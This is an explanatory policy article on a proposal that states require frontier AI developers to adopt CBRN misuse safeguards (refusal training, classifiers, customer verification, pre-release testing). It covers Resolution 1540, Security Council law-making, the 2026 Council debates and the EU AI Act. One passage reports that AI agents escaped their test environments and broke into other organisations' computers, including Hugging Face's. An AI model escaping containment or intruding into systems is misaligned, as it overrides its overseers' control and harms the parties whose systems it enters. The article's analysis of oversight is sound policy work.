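# Requiring states to impose misuse safeguards on frontier AI developers

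## What the obligation would require, and of whom

The duty to impose misuse safeguards on frontier AI developers is a proposed rule of international law. Every state would have to require its frontier developers, the companies and institutions that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to guard those models against people who want help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In early December 2026, no treaty or UN resolution placed such a duty on any state. The proposal is modelled on the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004), which obliges all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-State actors, meaning people and groups that do not act under the lawful authority of a state.

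The proposal copies the resolution's two-step structure. An international instrument requires each state to pass a law, and that law binds developers. A company in California or Hangzhou would answer to a regulator or court in its own country, not to the United Nations.

The obligation would reach companies through national law because it was states, not companies, that joined the UN Charter and agreed to carry out the Security Council's decisions. Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council, concluded in 2008 that those decisions bind member states and the UN itself, with some doubt about non-members and regional organisations. The limit is less clear in practice, because since the early 1990s the Council has also addressed demands directly to rebel groups, militias and terrorist organisations, and often seems to mean them as binding. Even so, a duty to run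 a testing programme is poorly suited to being imposed directly by the Council. Someone has to demand the documents, fine the company that withholds them and hear its appeal, and states have the regulators and courts to do this.

Resolution 1540 also places its obligations on states, which regulate companies through national law. The Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the Charter, which lets it respond to a threat to peace with decisions that bind all member states without their individual consent. The resolution mentions industry only once, in paragraph 8(d), where the Council calls on states to inform companies and the public of "their obligations under such laws", meaning national laws. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) pointed out early on that the resolution does not authorise force, and that its effect would depend largely on whether the monitoring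 committee and supportive states could get it implemented worldwide.

### The three safeguards

A misuse safeguard is any technical or organisational measure that makes it harder for a user to get an AI model's help with a weapon. Three are mentioned most often.

A developer trains its model to decline weapons requests, which engineers call refusal training. Most large developers also use classifiers, separate models that check the main model's inputs or outputs and block or flag dangerous content.

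Customer verification means checking who a customer is, and sometimes why they want access, before or during use. It allows developers to offer trusted access, which gives vetted users, such as biologists, capabilities that the developer blocks for everyone else.

Pre-deployment testing means measuring a model's dangerous capabilities and the strength of its safeguards before release. The developer uses the results to decide what protection the model needs, or whether to release it.

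In a hypothetical case, a doctoral student whose virus cultures keep dying asks a chatbot what is going wrong. Before release, the developer's testers found the model worryingly good at this kind of laboratory troubleshooting, so the developer added a classifier to detect questions about it. The student's question triggers the classifier, and the model explains the general biology but declines to answer the rest. The university then applies for trusted access, and the model answers in full once the developer has confirmed that the laboratory exists and that the student works there. Someone who asked the same question from an anonymous account would still get only the general biology. The main argument for asking developers to verify customers as well as block requests is that developers can't tell these two people apart by the wording of their requests.

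### Why anyone wants this

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a synthesis of the evidence by more than 100 experts, finds that general-purpose models can generate instructions relevant to biological and chemical weapons, troubleshoot procedures and explain how to overcome technical obstacles. Much of this information is already on the internet, but models let novices find and understand it faster. Models also supply some of the practical knowledge that people normally gain through laboratory work. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols.

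In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both released models with heightened safeguards because their tests could not rule out danger, though both said they had no definitive evidence of it. Google DeepMind added protections the same year after a model reached an early-warning threshold for chemical and biological risk.

Researchers have not established how much uplift models provide, meaning how much better a person does a dangerous task with a model than with other available means. One recent study found that models without safeguards helped substantially more than internet access alone on stand-in tasks for acquiring a bioweapon. Earlier studies found small effects or none, but they had few participants and tested models that soon became outdated. An experiment realistic enough to settle the question might break national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, so researchers measure help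 with harmless procedures instead. Even with perfect instructions, a novice would still need equipment, regulated materials and manual skill, and some experts think these barriers remain high. Experts also disagree about whether beginners or people with training gain more from a model.

This evidence supports precaution better than it supports any estimate of how likely an attack has become. It is also narrower than the proposal. Bengio and colleagues have a chapter on biological and chemical risks, with thinner research on the chemical side, but none on nuclear or radiological weapons. They also warn that many safeguards have never been thoroughly tested, and that people can remove them from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. One survey they cite found that 3% of 375 specialised AI tools for biology had any safeguards. A duty that binds only frontier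 developers would not cover most of those tools.

### What Resolution 1540 makes states do

Ahlström writes in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* that proliferation to non-State actors was not on the international agenda before the attacks of 11 September 2001, even though the Aum Shinrikyo sect had used nerve agent in Tokyo in 1995. The older treaties mostly governed what states did themselves. Resolution 1540 addressed this gap, and its operative paragraphs, which set out what states must do, are short enough to discuss one at a time.

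Paragraph 1 bars states from giving any form of support to non-State actors who try to develop, acquire, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. For AI, this would matter mostly where a government trains or runs a model itself.

Paragraph 2 requires states to adopt and enforce laws that prohibit non-State actors from making, acquiring or using such weapons, and from attempting, assisting, financing or being an accomplice to any of these acts. A person who builds a weapon with a chatbot's help therefore already falls under the laws that paragraph 2 requires. The resolution defines a non-State actor as any individual or entity acting without a state's lawful authority, which includes companies. The United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)* stress that this is broader than "terrorist". A developer that knowingly helped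 a weapon-maker would presumably be assisting. It is less clear whether a developer would be assisting if its model answered a question that no employee ever saw, because the Council did not specify what someone who assists must know or intend, and left the laws to each state's "national procedures". Paragraph 2 also does not require companies to take precautions.

Paragraph 3 covers precautions and is the real precedent for the AI proposal. It requires states to set up domestic controls to prevent proliferation, including controls over "related materials". They must account for such items and secure them, protect them physically, police their borders against trafficking, and run export controls with penalties for violations. The export controls must include checks on who will finally receive the goods, known as end-user controls, which are similar to customer verification.

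The Council set no numbers or technical standards for any of this. The measures must be "appropriate" and "effective", and each state decides what that means. This helped make one text usable for countries with very different industries. But if an AI duty used the same two adjectives without further detail, a government could claim that a voluntary code of conduct satisfied it.

In paragraph 4 the Council set up a committee of all its members to report on how states carry out the resolution, and called on states to file a first report within six months. The committee's original life was two years at most. Later resolutions have kept extending it, most recently to 30 November 2032 under Resolution 2663 (2022), which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints. It is not a sanctions committee, and it neither investigates nor prosecutes violations.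 (How well states have done is a separate matter, and the record is uneven.)

Under paragraph 5, nothing in the resolution may conflict with or alter the rights and obligations of parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention or the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, or change the responsibilities of the two agencies that inspect nuclear and chemical facilities. The preamble adds that non-proliferation should not hamper peaceful cooperation in materials, equipment and technology. An AI version would need something similar, if only because the student whose cultures are dying may well work in a country that fears losing access to foreign models.

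In paragraph 7, the Council recognised that some states lack the laws, experience or money to comply, and it invited other states to help on request but did not require them to. The shortage would be worse for AI, because a justice ministry that can draft a criminal statute may have nobody who can judge whether a developer's tests were adequate.

The operative paragraphs of Resolution 1540 cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but not radiological weapons. An AI duty that covers "CBRN" weapons would therefore go further than the resolution.

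### Whether the text already covers AI models

If paragraph 3 already obliged states to control AI models, a new instrument would be largely redundant. Whether it does depends on a footnote's definition of related materials. The footnote covers "materials, equipment and technology" that are covered by relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements, or appear on national control lists, and that could be used for the design, development, production or use of the weapons or their means of delivery.

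The argument that AI is covered starts from the word "technology". Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, explains that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member states coordinate their controls on nuclear exports, defines controlled technology as information required for the development, production or use of any item on its lists. The definition doesn't require the information to be on paper or to come from a human teacher. If a model gives a user the information needed to produce a listed item, that is a transfer of controlled technology, and paragraph 3 obliges the state to have controls over such transfers. Later resolutions lend this reading some support. In the preamble to Resolution 1977 (2011), the Council stressed the need to control intangible transfers of technology and access to information that could be used for such weapons. In Resolution 2663, it again called on states to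 take "rapid advances in science and technology" into account.

However, hardly any state's export-control list includes general-purpose chatbots. Kim compares AI to a field of study, which is generally not a controlled item and becomes one only when it is applied to something that is. His example is an engineer who knows how to detect anomalies in data, a skill with many civilian uses, and who writes software to find faults in equipment that produces controlled materials. The software raises a technology-transfer concern, but the general skill does not. By the same logic, a particular answer from a chatbot might be controlled technology even though the chatbot is not. Many answers would also be exempt because export-control regimes generally exclude information already in the public domain.

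Punzi (2024) goes further in *New technologies and AI*, arguing that dual-use technology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses, seems to fall outside Resolution 1540 altogether because the resolution's provisions concern applications with the specific purpose of proliferation. That is hard to reconcile with the footnote, where the test is whether an item *could* be used for a weapon, and with the Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines that Kim cites, which cover dual-use equipment and software. Nicolini, in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, observes that the resolution never mentions AI or software, but the lists to which the footnote refers can include both. Nicolini is also writing mainly about drones and autonomous weapons, and expressly sets aside AI's role in making nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

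The better reading is that Resolution 1540 covers some of what a model might tell a user but does not clearly cover the model itself. Even on a broader reading that covers the model, the measures in paragraph 3 would not suit AI well. Accounting, physical protection and border checks make sense for a file of model parameters that a thief might copy. But they offer little guidance on what a chatbot should decline to answer, and none of them involves testing a model before release.

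A state could close part of the gap on its own by adding certain models to its national control list, and the footnote would then apply. But no state has to do this. According to United Nations guidance, the committee neither endorses nor requires any particular list. Writing the entry is also difficult. When the US government moved in 2020 to control software for analysing geospatial images, its criteria included the use of a deep convolutional neural network. According to Kim, companies objected that this merely described a widely used technique for classifying images.

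Governments have raised the problem, but this has not changed what states must do. According to the United Nations summary of a 2025 Council meeting, the Republic of Korea's delegate asked the committee to consider whether the template it uses to track each state's measures, last revised in 2017, was still adequate given new technology. *1540er Issue #4* (2026), from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), reports that AI was a central theme at an export-control forum in Manila in March 2026.

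Punzi wants the scope of Resolution 1540 widened to cover AI explicitly, and Nicolini would accept either a revision or a separate resolution. Kim warns whoever drafts the text that the use a customer declares is a poor guide to what they will do with a model, because they can adapt it to new purposes through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data. Anyone can also rent a model through the cloud without importing anything. That leaves the user's identity as the main sign of risk. But beyond well-known terrorist groups, governments disagree about which users are dangerous, and a check on users can turn into a check on nationality. Some states feared in 2004 that the resolution would be used against states as well as non-State actors, and a customer-verification duty would give them new grounds for that fear.

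## Choosing the instrument that binds states

Resolution 1540 does not clearly cover AI models, so a duty on states to require misuse safeguards needs a new text. The form of that text determines which governments it can bind. There are four realistic forms.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Vote | Speed | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter VII resolution | All UN member states, including any that object | Nine of the Council's 15 members, with no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States | Weeks or months, then binding at once | None for a single state; only the Council can end it |
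| New treaty | States that ratify it | Usually consensus among negotiators, then each state's own ratification | Several years | Withdrawal, usually after some months' notice |
| Amendment or decision under a weapons treaty | Parties to that treaty; some amendments bind only those that accept them | Consensus for most decisions; stricter rules for amendments | A decision can come at the next conference; an amendment takes years | Withdrawal from the whole treaty |
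| Coalition or G20 standard | Participating governments, politically but not legally | Agreement of all participants | Months | At any time |

A Chapter VII resolution is clearly the best instrument in principle, because it is fast and universal and no state can withdraw from it. But any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto it, and two of them, the United States and Russia, argued in September 2026 against giving the Council a role like this.

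### How the Council can order states to pass laws

The Council's power comes from four articles of the UN Charter. Under Article 39, the Council first determines that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. Article 41 then lets it decide on measures short of armed force. The article's examples are mostly sanctions, such as cutting off trade, but in the *Tadić* case of 1995 the appeals judges of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal held that the list, which didn't include tribunals like theirs, was only illustrative. All members agree in Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions. Article 48 lets the Council require action from all members or only some, so a resolution could in principle address only the states where frontier developers work. That would spare most governments the administrative work, but a developer could then move to a state that the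 resolution left out.

The Council long used these powers only on particular conflicts, even in the 1990s, when it was running territories and setting up war crimes tribunals (Marschik, *The Security Council as World Legislator*, 2005). But in Resolution 1373, adopted seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it ordered all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets, with no end date and no named country as the target. The sponsors left out a definition of terrorism because they wanted a quick vote and a General Assembly committee had been stuck on the definition for years. In 2004, the Council applied the same method to weapons in Resolution 1540.

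Resolution 2396 (2017), on people who travel abroad to fight for terrorist groups, is less famous but a closer precedent for AI. In it, the Council decided that states must require airlines to send passenger information to national authorities. The AI proposal has the same structure, in which the Council instructs states and states instruct companies, and in both cases companies must, among other things, know who their customers are. However, the airlines already had technical guidelines. *“Legislative Power” of the United Nations Security Council* (Wang, 2025) cites guidance on passenger data from 2006 and 2014, some of it written jointly by customs, airline and civil aviation bodies. The Council was therefore making an existing practice compulsory. There is no such agreed international standard for refusing weapons requests or testing models.

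The choice of verb also matters. In March 2024, the Council demanded a ceasefire in Gaza in Resolution 2728. The United States called the resolution non-binding, but Wang notes that China, Slovenia and Sierra Leone were among those insisting that it was binding. A drafter who wants to avoid that argument should write that the Council is "acting under Chapter VII" and "decides that all States shall", as in Resolution 1540.

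### The dispute over a world legislature

The lawyer Paul Szasz named this practice in a 2002 article, *The Security Council Starts Legislating*. He observed that in Resolution 1373 the Council had for the first time used Chapter VII to give orders to all states without disciplining any particular country. He welcomed the new tool, provided that the Council used it prudently. Some diplomats also described the Council's work as legislative. *The Security Council as World Legislature* (Talmon, 2005) quotes the Council's president in April 2004 as expecting that the Council would need to do more and more legislative work. Talmon called such statements revolutionary because lawyers had long accepted that no international legislature existed.

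Critics objected first that states had not consented. International law mostly binds states that have agreed to it, usually by treaty, but a Security Council resolution lets 15 governments write rules for more than 190. The obvious answer is that every UN member consented in advance when it accepted Article 25 of the Charter.

Matthew Happold's objection in *Security Council Resolution 1373 and the Constitution of the United Nations* (2003) is harder to answer in this way because it concerns what the members agreed to. The Council has only the powers that states delegated to it in the Charter. Happold argues that they delegated a power to deal with particular situations, and that the Council exceeded it by imposing general obligations of unlimited duration. If he is right, the members' consent to Article 25 doesn't answer the objection, because they agreed to carry out only decisions that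 the Council had the power to make.

Governments repeated both objections in the open debate on Resolution 1540 in April 2004. Wang lists Algeria, Pakistan, India, Switzerland, Iran, Egypt, Mexico, South Korea and Nepal among the states that raised the matter. India warned that law-making by the Council could upset its balance with the General Assembly. Switzerland thought treaties were the proper route and would accept Council legislation only in exceptional circumstances and to meet an urgent need. According to Wang, the United States, Russia, France and China largely ignored the question of the Council's mandate. Britain replied that the resolution was not legislation because it aimed to strengthen existing treaties and bring more states into them. Britain's answer would be weaker for AI because there is no treaty on misuse safeguards to strengthen, but a drafter could present the duty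 as a way to carry out the bans on biological and chemical weapons.

The Council's practice is the best reply to the critics. It adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously, with Algeria and Pakistan voting in favour, and has kept renewing the committee's mandate. It used the method again in Resolution 2178 (2014), which made states criminalise travel for terrorism, and in the airline rules of 2017. Hou (2023) also counts resolutions against migrant smuggling as Council legislation. The International Court of Justice has held since 1962 that the UN is presumed to act within its powers when it acts for one of its stated purposes, and no court has a general power to annul a Council resolution. Wang rejects the idea that the Council has become a legislature and regards these resolutions as a misuse of a power it does have, but still concludes that they bind states.

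An AI resolution that passed would very probably be binding, but the Council's record suggests that passing one would be difficult. Wang finds that the Council has largely stopped legislating in the past decade, having learned from its experience with Resolution 1540, and thinks that shifts in world politics have made it impossible to expand the practice. The airline rules are recent enough to be an exception. In April 2024, however, Russia vetoed an American and Japanese draft against putting nuclear weapons in orbit, which the 1967 Outer Space Treaty already bans, and a rival Russian draft failed the next month for lack of votes. If the permanent members cannot agree to repeat an existing rule about space, they will find it harder to agree on a new one about AI.

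Happold's objection is still useful for drafting, because an expiry date would meet the complaint about unlimited duration. It would also make the veto help the duty's opponents rather than its supporters. If the duty has no end date, any permanent member can block its repeal, but if it lapses after, say, five years, any permanent member can end it by blocking renewal. Given how fast AI changes, an expiry date with a review about a year beforehand seems the better choice, and it might reassure a government that fears being stuck with a bad rule.

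### Whether AI misuse threatens the peace

The Council can use this power only after it makes a determination under Article 39. The Charter sets no standard of proof and does not define a "threat to the peace", a phrase the Council has read broadly. In 2014 it found that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was such a threat, although no government or armed group had caused it.

In September 2026, France argued that AI makes expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses more accessible in the cyber, biological and chemical domains, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). This would bring AI within the Council's remit. Nobody can say how much more likely wider access makes an attack, but the Council didn't have such an estimate in 2004 either.

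The same centre's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* (2026) is more cautious and calls AI's implications for Article 39 underdeveloped. It points out that the Council was built to respond to identifiable actors and attributable conduct, while AI often obscures who is responsible. That is a serious problem in cases of cyberattacks or automated targeting, but it matters less for the weapons duty, because the Council already found in Resolution 1540 that the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons threatens the peace, whoever is behind it.

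A drafter should therefore rely on the old determination and describe AI models as a new way for non-State actors to get help with such weapons. Declaring that AI itself threatens the peace would be much more provocative and would start arguments about a technology that most governments want. It would also require evidence about AI in general, and much of what the Council heard in September concerned a different problem. The incidents that led up to that meeting involved AI agents that escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' computers, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. These incidents are good evidence that developers can lose control of their systems, but they provide little evidence about whether a chatbot will help someone make a nerve agent.

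### What the Council heard on 23 September 2026

France held the Council's presidency that month and called the meeting at ministerial level. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reported that it was the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. It was a briefing, so the Council did not vote on a text. France had some allies on the subject, having joined Denmark, Greece and Slovenia in a statement on AI and international security on 31 December 2025, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, but it is the only one of the four with a veto.

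Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called for licensing frontier AI. Licensing is stricter than a duty to install misuse safeguards, because a company must wait for a regulator to agree that it has complied before releasing its model, rather than judging that for itself.

Two heads of companies that the duty would bind asked for international rules. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what models can do and for assessing their risks, as well as fast systems for reporting incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made three proposals:

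- narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons;
- ways for states to assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments;
- common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, with notification of incidents that affect global security.

Amodei's first proposal is the easiest to get through the Council but would change the least. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its parties to develop biological weapons by any means, and Resolution 1540 already requires states to outlaw attempts by non-state actors. A ban on using AI to develop these weapons would mostly restate both. It would add a new obligation only if states also promised to make developers take precautions. His third proposal is closer to that, but it requires the kind of detail that tends to break up a consensus.

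The governments were further apart than the companies. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to constrain it with a new global governance structure. He warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also rejected "a globalist scheme of control" and that Washington had asked the G20 not to govern AI.

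Britain took nearly the opposite view. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments must ensure that AI is safe and AI companies are transparent (Shang and Tan, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the meeting, urged states to write common rules within the UN.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked that development and security receive equal weight. He also warned against technology cliques and "digital hegemony", as ABC News reported, and promoted open-source models. These positions do not rule out a duty to install misuse safeguards, but they suggest that China would resist any version that let Western governments decide who may use advanced AI or that made open release impossible.

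Russia objected to using the Security Council as the forum. Its deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, said that the Western group dominates the Council and could impose a self-serving approach on everyone else, and that Africa, Asia and Latin America have too few seats. RAPSI's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026) reports that he preferred specialised bodies working by consensus and wanted fair access to AI for all states. India and others made similar objections in 2004, when Russia said little about the Council's mandate. Repkin also said that states put human control of AI into practice at national level. A resolution like 1540 is compatible with that because it leaves each state to write its own law, so Russia may object more to the Council than to the duty itself.

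Russia's deputy ambassador Dmitry Chumakov told the Russian state outlet Sputnik that in November a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI over Western opposition (*Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative*, 2026). The Assembly can pass such a text by majority and no state has a veto, but its resolutions on subjects like this are only recommendations.

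In the Council on 24 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to agree on common baselines for the most advanced models, shared ways of measuring and checking their dangers, and "the safeguards those risks demand", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also called for a multilateral framework with independent oversight and said that companies must be accountable. These proposals fairly describe what the duty would need, but he proposed building on the UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which can bind a state.

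### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Three days after the September meeting, the United States and China announced their own agreement, reached during Xi Jinping's state visit, to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are almost the same except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The two governments scheduled the next exchange for November.

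By the middle of that month, neither government had yet said who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

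The channel does very little for the weapons duty. It covers two states, creates no obligation for developers and works only after something has gone wrong. It is more interesting as a sign of what the two governments might accept. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the American agenda for the talks to include checks on advanced systems before release, though China's public summary did not list that item. An administration that rejects global governance was apparently willing to discuss pre-deployment testing with its main rival. It seems to object more to international institutions than to the safeguards.

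### Treaties, new and old

A new treaty would remove the consent objection, since it binds only the states that join, but it would be slow. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a decade to negotiate, opened for signature in 1993 and entered into force in 1997. In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty. An AI treaty that took as long would describe models no longer in use, unless negotiators put the technical requirements in an annex that the parties could update without ratifying the treaty again. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention used such a procedure in 2019 to add the Novichok nerve agents to their list of controlled chemicals.

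Using an existing treaty would save some of that time. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention already obliges each party to take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the development of biological weapons on its territory. At their next review conference, due by 2027, the parties could declare that these measures now include requiring misuse safeguards of frontier AI developers. A declaration wouldn't need ratification. The parties have interpreted the convention this way before. In 1996 they agreed that it in effect bans the *use* of biological weapons, although the text doesn't expressly say so.

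A declaration would need consensus, which states have found hard to reach at review conferences. In 2001, talks on a protocol to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed when the United States rejected the draft. A declaration would also carry less legal weight than an amendment, since states could disagree about whether it created a duty or only encouraged them to act. An amendment takes effect only once a majority of parties accept it, and it binds only those that do. Amending the Chemical Weapons Convention is harder still, because a single vote against a proposal can defeat it.

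The older treaties also cover different weapons. One covers biological weapons and toxins, another covers chemical weapons, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not cover radiological weapons. A single duty covering all CBRN weapons would therefore require several decisions by different groups of states. But the evidence that AI helps is strongest for biology, so a decision on biological weapons alone would address much of the known problem.

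### Coalitions and the G20

A group of willing governments could agree on a standard without waiting for anyone else. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an international body that certifies states rather than companies, by checking whether each state's AI regulation meets agreed minimum standards. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. The threat of losing markets would push states to comply, in place of the legal compulsion of a Chapter VII resolution. The design suits a duty imposed through national law, but it needs members with large markets, and a trade ban would look to China and Russia like the technology clique that Fu Cong warned about.

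Britain wants to use the G20. Miliband said it will seek a single set of global standards for safe AI development when it leads the group in 2027. The G20 includes the United States, China, India and the European Union, which covers nearly all the governments that matter here. But it works by consensus, so in practice every member has a veto. The United States leads the group in 2026 and has asked it not to take up AI. A British text would therefore need American agreement within about a year of that request.

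Even without the United States, a smaller coalition could agree on what a good test or a good refusal looks like and write this into its members' laws, which foreign companies would have to follow to sell in those countries. This would be slow and partial, but it would produce the kind of standard that AI lacks and that airlines had in 2017.

### What could pass, and what would change that

The veto is only a partial reason to avoid the Security Council. The United States and China would have to agree whatever the instrument, because a treaty without them would leave out most of the companies it was written for. The choice of instrument matters more for Russia, which can veto a Council resolution but whose absence from a treaty would do little damage as long as no important developer moved there.

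As of early December 2026, a binding resolution with a full set of safeguards had almost no chance of passing, but a more modest resolution might pass. The Center on International Cooperation thinks a new Council body for AI would require a consensus that the permanent members don't have, and recommends adapting existing mechanisms instead. For the weapons duty, this means using the 1540 Committee. The Council could ask it to collect information on what states require of AI developers, or could call on states to consider misuse safeguards when they carry out paragraph 3. Neither step creates an obligation or a new institution, so it is harder to describe them as global governance. The comprehensive review that the committee must hold in late 2027, five years into its current mandate, would be a natural time for both.

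An agreement between the United States and China could make a binding text possible. If their dialogue produced even a short common list of pre-release checks, they could bring it to the Council together, and Russia would have to decide whether to veto something China supported. National laws would also help, because a government gives up little by accepting an international duty that its companies already meet at home.

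The other is an attack, or a narrowly averted one, in which an AI model had clearly helped. The Council adopted Resolution 1373 less than three weeks after the attacks of 11 September. It acted that quickly partly by leaving "terrorism" undefined, and an AI resolution written as quickly might not specify which developers it covered or what counted as a safeguard. Governments that want a better text would have to draft it before there is a majority for it.

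## What the EU AI Act already makes developers do

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market to assess and reduce the large-scale harm those models may cause, which the Act calls systemic risk. Since August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine developers that don't. The Act is the closest precedent for the proposed duty, although it covers much more than weapons and mostly lets developers choose their own safeguards.

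### Article 55

The central provision is Article 55, which puts four obligations on these developers. (The Act calls them "providers", and presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or arithmetic operations.)

Two of the obligations matter most for weapons, and RGPD's *Article 55* reproduces their wording. A developer must evaluate its model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do something harmful. The developer must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", whether they come from developing the model, putting it on the market or using it. It has to report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

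The Act is more than a transparency law because Article 55 requires developers to "mitigate" risks. A developer that found its model could help a novice make a pathogen would breach the article if it did nothing about the danger, even if it had tested the model thoroughly and published the results. But the article does not specify how, or how far, developers must reduce the risk.

The Act covers weapons through its definition of systemic risk, although Article 55 itself does not mention them. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* gives this definition beside the text. It covers risks specific to the most advanced capabilities that have a significant impact on the EU market, for example through foreseeable harm to public health or security. A recital in the Act's preamble gives CBRN risks as an example. When enforcement began, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI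 Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) listed CBRN incidents first among the harms that developers must address.

It is less clear whether the makers of specialised biology models have these obligations. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that the makers of ESM3, a model for designing proteins, should have them, but finds the Act's wording ambiguous.

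### How the Code of Practice deals with weapons

Article 55 alone is too general for a developer to follow, so the Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. The Code's chapter on systemic risk, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, contains ten commitments that together give a developer a procedure for CBRN risk.

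The developer first writes a safety framework, its policy for assessing and limiting severe risks. It gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

Next, the developer identifies the risks its model could pose. It decides for itself whether most kinds of harm are relevant, but every signatory to the Code must analyse the risks of CBRN attacks and accidents, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and mass manipulation. For CBRN, the signatory considers in particular whether the model would make such weapons significantly easier to develop, acquire or use, or significantly more harmful.

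To analyse the risk, the developer describes how an attack might come about, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The tests must be at least state of the art and include some open-ended probing for surprises. Studies of human uplift are one suggested method. The estimate can be a probability or a word such as "moderate".

The developer must also say how much risk it will accept. For CBRN risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do and outline the protection each tier requires. At least one tier must be beyond what its model has reached. The developer must also leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something or users get around its safeguards. However, each developer defines its own tiers, so two companies could protect equally dangerous models differently.

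If the risk is too high, the developer must add safeguards and repeat the analysis before going ahead. Where necessary, it must withhold, restrict or recall the model. In the virus culture example, the developer might have a tier for models that can help a beginner as much as an experienced virologist could. If the model reached that tier, the developer could add a classifier, have skilled testers try to defeat it, and estimate the risk again. It could release the model if the remaining risk plus the safety margin was within its limit.

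A developer normally sends the AI Office a report on a model by the day of release. The report justifies the decision to release the model, describes the developer's tests with at least five random samples from each relevant test, and lists the safeguards and their limitations. The developer must usually update the report on its most capable models at least every six months. It does not need the Office's approval before release, as it would under the licensing system that Bengio recommended to the Security Council. It may also remove from the report anything that national security laws require it to. That exception is a bigger problem for weapons than for most other risks, because a government may well classify a model's results on a nuclear or biological test.

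Signatories must also report serious incidents, within ten days if their model's involvement led to a death and within five for a serious cybersecurity breach. These deadlines apply only once harm has occurred. If a developer catches a user planning a chemical attack and closes the account in time, this is a near miss under the Code. The developer must consider near misses when it reviews its framework and reports, but has no deadline for reporting them to the AI Office. A weapons duty should include such a deadline, because foiled attempts may be the only warning that regulators get.

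### Which safeguards the Code requires

The Code requires safety mitigations to be "appropriate" and robust against people who try to defeat them. One example it lists is allowing only vetted users to access the API, the interface through which customers' software uses a model.

| Measure | Status in the Code |
|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities before release | Required |
| Access for independent outside evaluators | Required, with an exception for models similar to ones already found safe |
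| Protection against theft of the model | Required, but developers may replace the listed measures with equivalent ones; weaker models and open-weight models are exempt |
| Appropriate and robust safety mitigations | Required, but the developer chooses which |
| Filtering dangerous or unsuitable training data | Example |
| Monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs, as classifiers do | Example |
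| Refusal training | Example |
| Staged access, such as vetting API users or withholding the model's parameters at first | Example |
| Tools that help others reduce the risk | Example |
| Techniques that give quantitative safety guarantees | Example |
| Ways to identify and monitor AI agents | Example |
| Newer methods, such as making a model's reasoning easier to inspect | Example |

Pre-deployment testing is the only one of the proposed duty's three safeguards that the Code makes compulsory. A developer could comply without refusal training if it showed that other measures were enough. The Code includes customer verification only as part of one kind of staged access and does not specify what vetting a user involves.

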